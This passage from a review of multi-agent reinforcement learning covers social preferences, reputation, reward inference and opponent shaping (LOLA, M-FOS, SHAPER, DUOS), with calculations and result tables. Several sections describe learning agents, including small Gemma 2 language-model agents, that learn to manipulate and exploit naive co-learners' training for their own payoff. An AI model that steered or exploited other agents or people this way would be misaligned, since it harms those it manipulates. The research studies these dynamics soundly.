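The agents that Wang and colleagues evolved could see what others earned, but not what they found rewarding. Baker gave agents direct information about each other's preferences and varied how reliable it was. His method, randomised uncertain social preferences, assigns new preferences in every episode, so no preference can spread or die out. The agents learn how to act on their current preferences and how far to trust the information about others' preferences.

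### A reward matrix and a noisy reading of it

At the start of each episode, the program splits the agents into groups at random and draws a matrix T. If rⱼ is the extrinsic reward of player j, agent i learns from the subjective reward

uᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼrⱼ.

Agents in different groups put no weight on each other. Within a group, the program draws each weight between 0 and 1, then rescales each row to sum to 1. No weight is negative, so agents range from selfish to altruistic but are never spiteful.

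In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each and a lone cooperator gets −2. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, whatever the partner does. For an agent that puts weight w on its partner's reward and 1 − w on its own, cooperating changes the weighted total by 4w − 2(1 − w), or 6w − 2. In a single round, the agent prefers to cooperate if w is above 1/3 and to defect if it is below.

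Suppose the program puts two agents in the same group. For agent 1, it draws a weight of 0.3 on itself and 0.2 on its partner. For agent 2, it draws 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on its partner. Rescaling gives the following matrix.

| | Weight on agent 1's reward | Weight on agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Agent 2** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, their game rewards are −2 and 4. Agent 1's subjective reward is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, which is more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection. Agent 2's subjective reward is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 4 = 2.8, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

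Each agent sees these numbers with random noise added, along with the noise level for each entry. The program draws that level between 0 and a maximum, σ_max, separately for each agent and entry. Agent 1 might read agent 2's weight of 0.2 as 0.65, with a noise level of 0.5, while agent 2 reads the same entry as 0.22, with a level of 0.05. Agent 1 then has weak evidence that agent 2 is an altruist, while agent 2 knows that its own weight is low. An agent's readings of its own weights are noisy too, so it can be unsure of its own preferences, unlike the players in most economic models.

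The noise affects only the network that chooses actions. A separate network, used only in training to predict future reward, receives the true matrix and every agent's readings.

For testing, Baker returned the agents to the original game. Each agent's weight was 1 on itself and 0 on everyone else, and the readings had no noise, so every agent could see that they were all selfish.

### Reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma

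In training, each round had a 10% chance of being the last, which makes cooperation the best reply to tit-for-tat even for a selfish player. Selfish learners still learned to defect against copies of themselves. Agents trained with random sharing learned to cooperate with their copies, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. They also defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity was more stable if training had included noise. Baker averaged each result over ten runs.

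He then varied how evenly group members shared reward. At one extreme, they counted each other's reward about as much as their own, as members of a team usually do in reinforcement learning. Under this fully shared reward, reciprocity emerged only when there was noise, and it emerged sooner with more noise.

With fully shared rewards, w is about 1/2 for both players if they are in the same group and 0 for both if they aren't. An agent with an exact reading therefore knows what its partner wants. The partner's earlier moves add no information, so the agent has little reason to learn to respond to them. If the reading is poor, those moves become useful evidence. In two-player training with uneven sharing, half of all episodes put the agents in one group, and w is above 1/3 in three-quarters of those cases. About 3/8 of partners would therefore cooperate in a single round and 5/8 would defect,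 and an agent with a poor reading can find out which kind of partner it has by watching. Baker compares this to a joint task that only one agent knows, where the others have to follow its lead.

This explanation depends on agents having different information, and not simply on noise. Baker checked this with σ_max at 0.5.

| What the two agents receive | Play against a copy | Play against fixed partners |
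|---|---|---|
| Separate noise levels and separate readings | Cooperation | Clear reciprocity |
| The same noise levels but separate readings | Cooperation | Weaker reciprocity, with frequent cooperation even with a constant defector |
| The same noise levels and the same readings | Defection | No reciprocity |

In the last row, the agents are as uncertain as before, but both have the same information, so neither can learn anything about the other's preferences from its moves.

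Reciprocity was also much less stable when agents did not train against older versions of the policy. In the main experiments, each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an older version. An older version may not act as its current preferences would suggest, which gives agents another reason to watch what their partners do.

When preferences are visible, theory predicts cooperation that depends on a partner's preferences instead of its past moves. Baker's reciprocity test could miss this. An agent that cooperated with partners whose reading showed a high w and defected against all others would score zero, because every partner in the test appears selfish. The results show that exact readings can prevent agents from learning to reciprocate behaviour, but not whether those agents responded to preferences. Testing that would require changing a partner's displayed weights while keeping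 its moves the same.

### A policy that takes preferences as an input

Baker's agents reciprocate because they have learned a conditional policy, not because they value reciprocity itself. An agent's weights on others' rewards are an input to the policy, so the same network can control an altruistic agent in one episode and a selfish one in the next.

Further training in the selfish game could test how firmly the policy is established. Reciprocity might survive, because a reciprocating partner makes cooperation rewarding, but the agents' reward would not preserve it if they drifted towards cooperating with everyone and then started to exploit one another.

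Across most of Baker's games, agents generally did better when he told them that their readings of the reward weights were as noisy as possible, even though the readings were exact and everyone was selfish. Only the stated reliability changed, while the policies, rewards and displayed weights stayed the same. This suggests that knowing for certain that a partner was selfish made the agents less cooperative. It is the closest Baker comes to changing what trained agents know while holding everything else fixed, but he gives no figures for it.

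### Uncertainty in the theory of repeated games

Economists had already shown that uncertainty about a partner can make cooperation rational. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied a game in which both players know the number of rounds. Two selfish players should defect in the last round. They should also defect in the round before it, since their choices there can't affect the last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People in experiments often cooperate for a while anyway.

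In the paper's main model, one player thinks there is a small chance, δ, that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other player is actually selfish, it can benefit by playing tit-for-tat anyway, which keeps its partner uncertain and gives the partner a reason to go on cooperating. Once it defects on a cooperating partner, the partner knows that it is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game.

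Baker's payoffs can be used to calculate how much doubt about a player's incentives is enough to make a selfish player imitate tit-for-tat. Halved so that mutual cooperation yields 1, they give 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Let δ be the probability the partner assigns to the player being committed to tit-for-tat. With n rounds left, the partner can secure an expected total of at least δn − 1 by cooperating until the first betrayal and defecting afterwards. A selfish player that imitates tit-for-tat earns nearly as much as its partner, so with many rounds left it has far more to lose than the 2 it could gain by defecting. By Kreps and colleagues' formula, it is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than (8 + 2δ)/δ rounds remain. With δ = 0.1 this is 82 rounds, whether the game lasts 200 rounds or 2,000. The true figure may be much lower, since Kreps and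 colleagues note that their bounds are loose.

Cooperation can survive even if the partner knows that it faces a selfish player, as long as the selfish player isn't sure that the partner knows. The selfish player keeps pretending not to be selfish, and the partner gains by acting as if it were fooled. Making a preference visible removes this source of cooperation only if the preference becomes common knowledge, meaning that both players know it is visible, both know that the other knows, and so on. An experiment that shows each agent its partner's reward function without letting the partner know would therefore not test the same thing as one that makes the reward functions common knowledge.

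The paper's other model is closer to Baker's experiments because players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Players can then cooperate until near the end, although permanent defection is also an equilibrium. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, both defect throughout.

In Kreps and colleagues' game, uncertainty makes cooperation rational when it otherwise would not be. Baker's agents train in a game with no known last round, where cooperation is already rational, and uncertainty helps them learn to cooperate. They also don't need to reason about what a partner believes, because they can learn by trial and error that partners stop cooperating after a defection.

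People seem to cooperate both to build a reputation and out of altruism. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested Kreps and colleagues' model on human players and found that it predicted cooperation well. But players who could not build a reputation also kept cooperating, even after 200 single-round games, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number were altruistic. Altruism can't explain cooperation in Baker's test, because the experimenter has set every social weight to zero.

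### Reputations among three agents

Baker tested whether agents could learn indirect reciprocity, which means deciding how to treat a player based on how it has treated others. Three agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each round, the program picked two at random to play while all three watched, and each agent carried a random code by which the others could recognise it. Episodes lasted 20 rounds on average.

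In one test, a fixed player that either always cooperated or always defected played against the third agent while a trained agent sat out. In the last round, the trained agent met the fixed player for the first time. Agents trained with noisy readings usually cooperated with the cooperator and defected against the defector. Selfish agents and agents trained with exact readings never learned to distinguish the two.

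A harder experiment tested whether agents could keep track of two reputations at once. A trained agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent. That partner then played a constant defector, and finally the first agent played both of them. The first agent had to avoid treating any retaliation by its partner against the defector as a sign of hostility. It cooperated more with its earlier partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from perfectly. Only agents that had trained with noise and with frequent practice against older policies learned to do this.

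In a closing remark, Baker says that adding antisocial preferences, by letting some weights in the matrix be negative, made reputation emerge much more stably, but he gives no numbers. The result is plausible, since misjudging a partner does more damage if some partners gain from one's losses. If it holds, meeting spiteful agents in training can help produce agents that choose whom to cooperate with. Baker doesn't report whether the agents with negative weights gave up reward to harm others, so the remark isn't evidence about spiteful behaviour.

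### Teams and outsiders

Baker built two further games in which agents must choose whom to cooperate with. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five players chooses another player or sits out. Two players who choose each other get 2 each. A player whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the player it chose gets 1. A player who leaves a partner for a third player can therefore earn 3 in that round: 2 from the new partnership and 1 for being chosen by the abandoned partner, who loses 2.

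Selfish agents formed no teams and earned no reward. Agents trained with random reward sharing formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole episode, and the pairs were more stable when uncertainty was higher. The agents shared no reward at test time, so staying with a partner was also a learned policy.

In Oasis, three simulated bodies compete for a single source of food. Each loses 1 unit of health per step, and the food restores between 2.1 and 2.7, enough for two agents but not three. An attack takes 5 units from its target. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each step they stay alive and lose 100 when they die. They return at the edge of the area 100 steps later.

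Among selfish agents, deaths were frequent and spread fairly evenly across all three. Agents trained with random sharing died less often and earned more on average. At the highest uncertainty, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two had learned to keep it away from the food. The two attackers gain the food that their victim would have eaten, so this harm is not spite. A method intended to encourage cooperation can therefore produce a coalition against an outsider, and average reward can rise while one agent does very badly. The coalitions controlled the food less consistently than agents that Baker assigned to fixed teams of two and one.

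Uncertainty made little difference to the collective return in Cleanup and Harvest. Random sharing raised it far above that of selfish agents in both games, whether or not the readings were noisy. But Baker didn't put a constant defector among the agents in either game, so uncertainty might still have affected whether they reciprocated.

### Caring about others without seeing their rewards

Mohamed and colleagues instead let agents see each other's observations and actions during training, but not each other's rewards. Inequity-averse and altruistic agents usually need to know every agent's reward, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

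Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the model to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. Mohamed and colleagues call this self-reference. For example, an agent that has learned that it gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple will estimate that another agent also gets 1 for eating one.

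They used the estimates in two ways. The first adds a social term to the agent's reward, as in earlier experiments on inequity aversion. The second changes the learning rule, giving an action more credit if things then went better than expected for others. Because this leaves the subjective reward unchanged, it is not a social preference in the strict sense. Some agents also had a "look-ahead", which estimated how much future reward an agent in another's position could expect.

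The table gives averages over eight runs that played no part in choosing the settings. "Altruistic" agents value the others' average reward.

| Agents | Escape Room total | Cleanup total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Altruistic, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Altruistic, estimates in the learning rule | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 |
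| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |

Agents can learn to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards, but most of these comparisons change more than what agents know about those rewards. The cleanest comparison uses altruistic agents without the look-ahead and replaces the true rewards of others with estimates. In Cleanup, these groups scored 1,512, almost the same as with true rewards. In Escape Room, they earned nothing, because agents that never reached the open door never learned that it was rewarding. In Harvest, they averaged −1,604, with enormous variation between runs.

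The inequity-averse agents did better in Cleanup with estimates of each other's rewards than with the true rewards, but probably not because the rewards were hidden. The agents with estimates also had a look-ahead, which credits cleaners with the apples they will soon have. Adding it roughly doubled what these agents produced, so without it they would have done worse than the agents with true rewards.

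The look-ahead failed when agents saw only the 15-by-15 area around them. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead produced nothing in Cleanup, although their estimates still correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. Agents with true rewards also produced nothing with the look-ahead, compared with 573 without it. The agents' predictions about another agent's future were unreliable because that agent's view showed a different part of the map.

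An agent that uses self-reference assumes that other agents value the same things it does. To test what happens when this is false, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Cleanup. Agents that estimated others' rewards could not detect the difference, and agents that were given the true rewards did not use this information. In both cases, the two agents ate about as many apples as the others and received about twice the reward.

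These experiments vary whether agents can observe the rewards others receive. No agent learned whether another was altruistic, envious or selfish. Estimates of others' rewards affected only training, since each policy acted on its own observations. The results therefore concern how agents can come to care for others when information is limited, and provide little evidence about how agents would respond if they could see each other's preferences.

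### Reading altruism from behaviour

An observer might be able to infer preferences that nobody displays. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked when someone who sees only behaviour can separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. They assume that agent i in a group of n maximises

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) Σ rₖ,

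where rᵢ is the reward it wants for itself, the sum runs over the other members, and λᵢ is its altruism, or its spite if negative.

Watching one group is generally not enough to separate an agent's own preferences from its concern for others. Suppose a cook always leaves the cooking to a colleague who enjoys it. The cook may dislike cooking or may want the colleague to enjoy it. If the cook also leaves the cooking to someone who gets nothing from it, dislike becomes the better explanation. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove more generally that, with one more agent than the game has places, an observer can identify every λᵢ exactly if each agent appears in two groups whose other members affect the game differently enough. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agents' exact policies and that these form an equilibrium in which better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen.

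They tested their methods on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. Four agents, with λ between −5 and 5, played in groups of three, and the observer received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. Errors were scaled so that guessing would be expected to score 1. The best method had an error of 0.024 with recordings from all four possible groups and 0.352 with the same number from one group. If guessing means picking any value in the range with equal probability, these correspond to typical errors in λ of about 0.6 and 2.4. Another method did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040), but was less reliable in four-player games.

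In this setting, the observer has less information than the agents it watches, which know each other's rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume this because the agents' behaviour would otherwise change as they learned about each other. The agents also don't try to mislead the observer, so the method is untested against the mimicry that a selfish player would use in Kreps and colleagues' model.

A cooking game showed what can go wrong when the separation fails. Three chefs, all selfish or slightly antisocial (λ between −0.25 and 0), worked in pairs. The best method estimated their altruism from recordings of all three pairs with about a tenth of the error it made using recordings of one pair. Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with an adjustable level of altruism. The partner built with their method behaved almost exactly like one built from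 the true rewards. With an existing method that learned from a single pair, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the chef working beside it, and sometimes left that chef worse off.

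## Self-interested agents that shape each other's learning

An agent that knows what another agent is trying to maximise, and how that agent learns, can predict how the other's behaviour will change and choose its own behaviour to steer that change. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The agents in these experiments nearly always maximise their own material payoff. Even so, they may learn to reciprocate or to exploit, and in some games they act as if they put a positive or negative weight on the other's payoff.

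### The LOLA update

Foerster and colleagues named their method Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the returns the agents can expect. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest, which is the gradient ∇₁V₁. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner about to take the step

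Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where η is the size of the step. It tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own return after that step. If the step is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The agent can influence Δθ₂, because the other's gradient depends on θ₁. Differentiating through Δθ₂ gives the direction in which a LOLA agent moves:

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁.

The first term is the naive learner's gradient. In the second term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's parameters alter the other agent's next update, and ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the other agent's parameters affects the first agent's expected return. Full differentiation would also produce a term for how θ₁ alters ∇₂V₁, which Foerster and colleagues dropped to focus on the direction of the other agent's learning.

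To compute the second term, an agent needs its opponent's payoffs, current parameters and learning rule. In small games the agent can calculate the derivatives exactly, and in larger ones it estimates them from thousands of simulated games. The version that models the opponent replaces θ₂ with the parameters that make the opponent's recent actions most likely. Many sets of network weights produce the same behaviour, so this estimate cannot recover the original weights. The agent also still needs to know the opponent's payoffs.

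A LOLA agent can therefore observe its opponent's preferences. But every opponent in these experiments is selfish, so the results don't show how a LOLA agent would treat an altruistic or spiteful one.

### How the extra term leads to reciprocity

In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues use, two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. A simplified version of the game, which is not from their paper, shows what the extra term does.

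Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and with probability q after its partner defects. The partner cooperates with probability y in every round. Over a long game, the partner's average payoff per round is −2 − y + 2(q + (p − q)y), and the gradient of this payoff with respect to y is 2(p − q) − 1. The partner therefore learns to cooperate only if p exceeds q by more than 1/2.

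If all three probabilities start at 1/2, agent 1's own gradient is −1/2 for both p and q, because cooperating lowers its payoff whichever move its partner made. A naive learner therefore lowers both equally and never becomes reciprocal. The LOLA term adds 4η to the gradient for p and subtracts 4η from the gradient for q, because raising p and lowering q both give the partner more reason to cooperate. With η = 0.4, the total gradient is 1.1 for p and −2.1 for q. The agent begins to reward cooperation and punish defection, although it doesn't value rewarding or punishing for its own sake.

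The LOLA term also lets agent 1 exploit its partner somewhat. Once the partner always cooperates and q has fallen to 0, agent 1's own gradient pushes p down by 1, while the LOLA term pushes it up by 2η(2 − p). With η = 0.4, the two balance at p = 0.75. The partner still gains by cooperating, so it continues, but it averages −1.5 while agent 1 averages −0.75.

In the full experiment, a policy consists of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Across 50 training runs, paired LOLA learners played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way* that the researchers were surprised that the strategy emerged.

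Two naive learners earned −1.99 each per round, and two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. In a mixed pair, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. A naive learner therefore earns more by switching to LOLA, whichever of the two rules its partner uses. The LOLA agent exploits the naive learner mildly, since the naive learner earns less than its partner but considerably more than it would with another naive learner.

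LOLA agents don't cooperate in every game. In matching pennies, one player wins when the two choices match and the other wins when they differ, so the players gain nothing by cooperating. LOLA agents nearly always learned to choose heads half the time, which is the game's equilibrium, while naive learners' strategies failed to converge.

### Altruism and spite without a preference

In Bester and Güth's quadratic game, where player 1 earns x₁(m + kx₂ − x₁), a policy is a single number, so it can't depend on what the partner did. The LOLA term then resembles a fixed concern for the partner's payoff. The following calculation, which is in neither paper, applies the LOLA rule to this game.

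Each unit of x₂ is worth kx₁ to player 1. A naive partner's next step is η(m + kx₁ − 2x₂), which grows by ηk for each unit of x₁. The LOLA term is the product of the two, ηk²x₁. If player 1 instead put weight a on its partner's payoff, the extra term would be akx₂. Two LOLA learners settle at the same choice, so the terms are equal when

a = ηk.

The two learners therefore settle as if each were altruistic when k = 0.5 and spiteful when k = −0.5. The table gives the payoffs for m = 1 and η = 0.5.

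| | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight that two LOLA learners appear to have | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Two naive learners | 0.4444 each | 0.1600 each |
| Two LOLA learners | 0.4628 each | 0.1551 each |
| LOLA learner facing a naive learner | 0.4464, partner 0.4605 | 0.1607, partner 0.1543 |

With η = 0.5, a naive learner reaches its best reply in a single step, so the LOLA learner accounts for the partner's full response when it chooses. Evolution favours altruism or spite in this game for the same reason, because a visible weight changes how the partner responds. The apparent weight equals the evolutionarily stable one, k/(2 − k), if η = 1/(2 − k).

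The LOLA learner's subjective reward is still its material payoff. Setting η to zero makes it choose as a selfish player would, but would not change the choices of an agent with a real preference for its partner's success or failure. Two LOLA learners do worse than two naive ones when k = −0.5, just as two spiteful players do worse than two selfish ones.

A LOLA learner's behavior would depend on its partner's preferences. If the partner puts weight a₂ on player 1's payoff, the extra term becomes ηk²(1 + a₂)x₁, so player 1 would do more to shape an altruistic partner than a selfish one. At a₂ = −1, where the partner cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, the term vanishes because the partner's learning in this game doesn't depend on x₁, and player 1 can't steer it. No LOLA experiment appears to have tested this prediction by varying the partner's preferences.

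### Repairs to the rule

Researchers soon found that two LOLA agents could harm each other by trying to shape each other's learning. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) illustrates this with a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways. Each rider pedals harder, expecting the other to comply, and both lose. The paper calls such agents "arrogant", and its method restores the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped.

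Restoring that term alone would not remove the apparent spite in the quadratic game. The same kind of calculation as before gives an apparent weight of ηk/(1 + ηk). With η = 0.5, apparent altruism falls from 0.25 to 0.2 when k = 0.5, but apparent spite strengthens from −0.25 to −1/3 when k = −0.5.

When two LOLA agents play each other, each also wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) explains that assuming a LOLA opponent instead doesn't remove the mismatch, because if both agents do so, each again faces an opponent more sophisticated than it assumes.

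*COLA* (2022) addresses this problem by searching for update rules that correctly predict each other. It trains two neural networks, one for each player's update, until each update is the best small step given the other player's actual update. In the quadratic game, one can solve this condition by hand for updates that are linear in the two choices. With η = 0.25, the apparent weight falls from 0.125 to about 0.065 for k = 0.5, and from −0.125 to about −0.065 for k = −0.5. With η = 0.5, the weight is zero, and each player jumps to the selfish equilibrium in one step wherever the other currently is, so neither can shape the other's learning. Much of the apparent altruism and spite in this game thus comes from each learner's mistaken assumption that the other is naive.

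Another difficulty is that LOLA's behaviour depends on a policy's parameterisation, the way the policy is represented as numbers. A program can store a probability of cooperation directly or as log-odds, where 0 means 50% and 2.2 means about 90%. Raising the log-odds by 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points at 50% but less than 1 point at 90%. Two agents that behave identically can therefore predict different learning steps. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced POLA to avoid this. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) describes POLA as an idealised LOLA that does not depend on the parameterisation. Each POLA update approximately solves a small optimisation problem by taking many gradient steps.

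These methods predict the next step of learning better, but they still need information about the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. LOLA also optimizes only one step ahead, so it can't trade losses over several updates for a gain from a later one.

### Shaping over many episodes

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) treats the whole course of an opponent's learning as a game in which each episode is one move. In this method, called M-FOS, the agent observes both players' current policies and chooses its policy for the next episode, while the opponent updates its own policy between episodes. The agent learns by ordinary trial and error which sequence of policies leads to the highest total return, without using derivatives of the opponent's learning.

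Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat, then starts to exploit its opponent once the opponent is cooperative enough. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, M-FOS earned about −0.51 and the naive learner about −2.14 in the published result, which Lee and colleagues closely reproduced. The simplified game above helps explain M-FOS's score. An agent that lowered p to just above 1/2 would earn about −0.5, leaving its partner with about −2 and only just enough reason to cooperate.

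The naive learner scores slightly below the −2 that it could guarantee by always defecting. This can happen because the learner keeps following gradients that point towards cooperation, even as the M-FOS agent changes what cooperation earns.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, earning −0.73 while the LOLA agent earned −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had found that an agent gained nothing by anticipating LOLA's next update, which suggested to them that LOLA might be hard to exploit. M-FOS was a more demanding test because it could plan over many updates.

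Choosing policies requires an agent with two levels, one that plays and one that steers, which becomes unwieldy in larger games. SHAPER, from 2024, combines the levels in one recurrent network. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi explain in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) that SHAPER needs to remember events within an episode to reciprocate, and events from earlier episodes to infer how its opponent is learning. It keeps its memory from one episode to the next, so it can do both without seeing the opponent's policy.

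More recent methods either estimate something about the opponent or rely on experience alone. As Lee and colleagues describe these methods, Advantage Alignment (2025) shapes through estimates of the opponent's values, so it still needs information about the opponent at every update. COALA-PG, which trains agents with "learning-aware policy gradients" (2025), and in-context co-player inference (2026) use sequence models that act on their own history of play, without an explicit model of the opponent's learning rule. The drawback is that these agents' learning algorithm is inside the same network that chooses their actions, so researchers have to infer the shaping from behaviour, whereas in LOLA they can read the shaping term directly from the equation.

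### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted these methods to language models. Each agent was a small version of Gemma 2, with about two billion parameters, and chose its move by producing a single token. One agent, a naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and was trained to maximize its total reward over all five.

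Both agents received a written description of the game and the outcome of the last round. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes that carried over between episodes, so it could observe the effects of its opponent's learning without access to the opponent's parameters.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. The table shows the average reward per round after training. In the last row, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the naive learner's payoffs unchanged.

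| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, altered reward | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. In Chicken, the shaper drove straight often enough early in training to make its opponent swerve. The Stag Hunt result came from the same kind of objective, but in that game the highest payoff required the opponent to do well too. Whether shaping hurts or helps an opponent depends on the game as well as the shaper's skill.

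The altered prisoner's dilemma combines shaping with a preference that the researchers supplied. Like the newcomers in the secret handshake, a shaper that values mutual cooperation at 6 prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Without shaping, two naive learners with the altered reward still ended in mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs. This shifted the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates while its opponent defects.

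The shaper had more information than its opponent, so the researchers tested whether information alone explained its success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken the better-informed player earned 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but the model's initial preference for certain letters had already favoured that player. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for its opponent's moves, the better-informed player always ended up swerving and earned 1.00 to the opponent's 3.00.

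This control rules out a longer record within one episode as the explanation. The better-informed naive learner had neither the shaper's memory across episodes nor its longer objective, so the control doesn't show whether the shaper needs one or both. The shapers succeeded against opponents that initially cooperated with a probability of about 75%, 50% or 25%, and when the wording and layout of the prompt changed.

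The opponent's 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma was also measured after 200 to 300 rounds of training updates. The opponent could have earned 1 by defecting, and might have returned to defection with further training. That return could be slow, because a learner that almost never defects has few chances to discover that defecting would earn it more. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't pair two shapers, so their results concern only how a shaper treats a naive learner.

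### A discovered update rule

Lee and colleagues tested shapers against naive learners and one another in a 2026 tournament. Their own entry, DUOS, uses a trained neural network as its update rule instead of a rule that researchers derived. After each match of 20 rounds, the network adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Its inputs for each of these situations are how often the situation arose, how often the opponent then cooperated, how likely the agent was to cooperate and how much the agent earned.

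Once trained, the rule receives the agent's own payoff matrix and both players' moves, but not the opponent's payoffs, parameters, policy or learning rule. During training, however, the program used both players' policies to calculate exact returns.

Lee and colleagues trained the rule over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, with each lifetime starting from a random policy. The program added noise to the rule's proposed changes and reinforced those that led to higher returns than other lifetimes with the same start. In the first stage, 40% of the opponents were copies of the rule, 40% were naive learners, and the rest were players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Lee and colleagues then repeated three steps six times. They trained exploiters against the current rule, added them to the opponents and continued training the rule.

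The next table shows results from the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An asterisk marks a version that Lee and colleagues adapted or reconstructed, and "OM" means the method models its opponent's policy from observed actions. Scores are average rewards per round over 50 matches, and the overall score excludes games between copies.

| Method | What it receives about its opponent | Overall score | Reward against a naive learner | Naive learner's reward |
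|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Actions in the last match | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA-OM | Actions and payoffs, with an assumed learning rule | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| SHAPER | Actions in all matches so far | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS | Policy after each match | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA-OM* | Actions and payoffs, with an assumed learning rule | 1.79 | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| COALA-PG* | Actions in all matches so far | 1.54 | 2.02 | 1.93 |

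DUOS had the highest overall score even though it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. A player that outscores its rival 2.10 to 1.30 still earns less than the 3 each player would get from mutual cooperation. Lee and colleagues compare this with Robert Axelrod's tournaments, which tit-for-tat won without outscoring its opponent in any match.

Access to an opponent's payoffs did not guarantee a better result. DUOS had no such access, yet it exploited the naive learner the most. The comparison doesn't measure the value of that information, because the methods also differ in how they learn and how far ahead they plan. In addition, all the opponents were selfish, so a method could learn in training what to expect of them without seeing their payoffs.

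DUOS and the naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, and DUOS was earning 4.39 per round. Over its lifetime, the naive learner averaged 0.90, less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting.

To test whether the final policy alone had this effect, Lee and colleagues took the policy DUOS had reached by match 50 and used it unchanged from the first match against the same naive learner. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds in the last match. DUOS's reward in that match fell to 1.37, and the naive learner's lifetime average rose to 1.15. The learner's cooperation in the original games therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. This is stronger evidence of shaping than a high score, since an agent can also score well by finding a good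 fixed reply.

The evidence doesn't extend to the Coin Game. There, DUOS used a different kind of rule, which could only scale an ordinary learning step up or down depending on the situation. DUOS learned to leave nearly every step unchanged, so it behaved like an ordinary learner and finished third of five, behind SHAPER and M-FOS.

### When shapers meet

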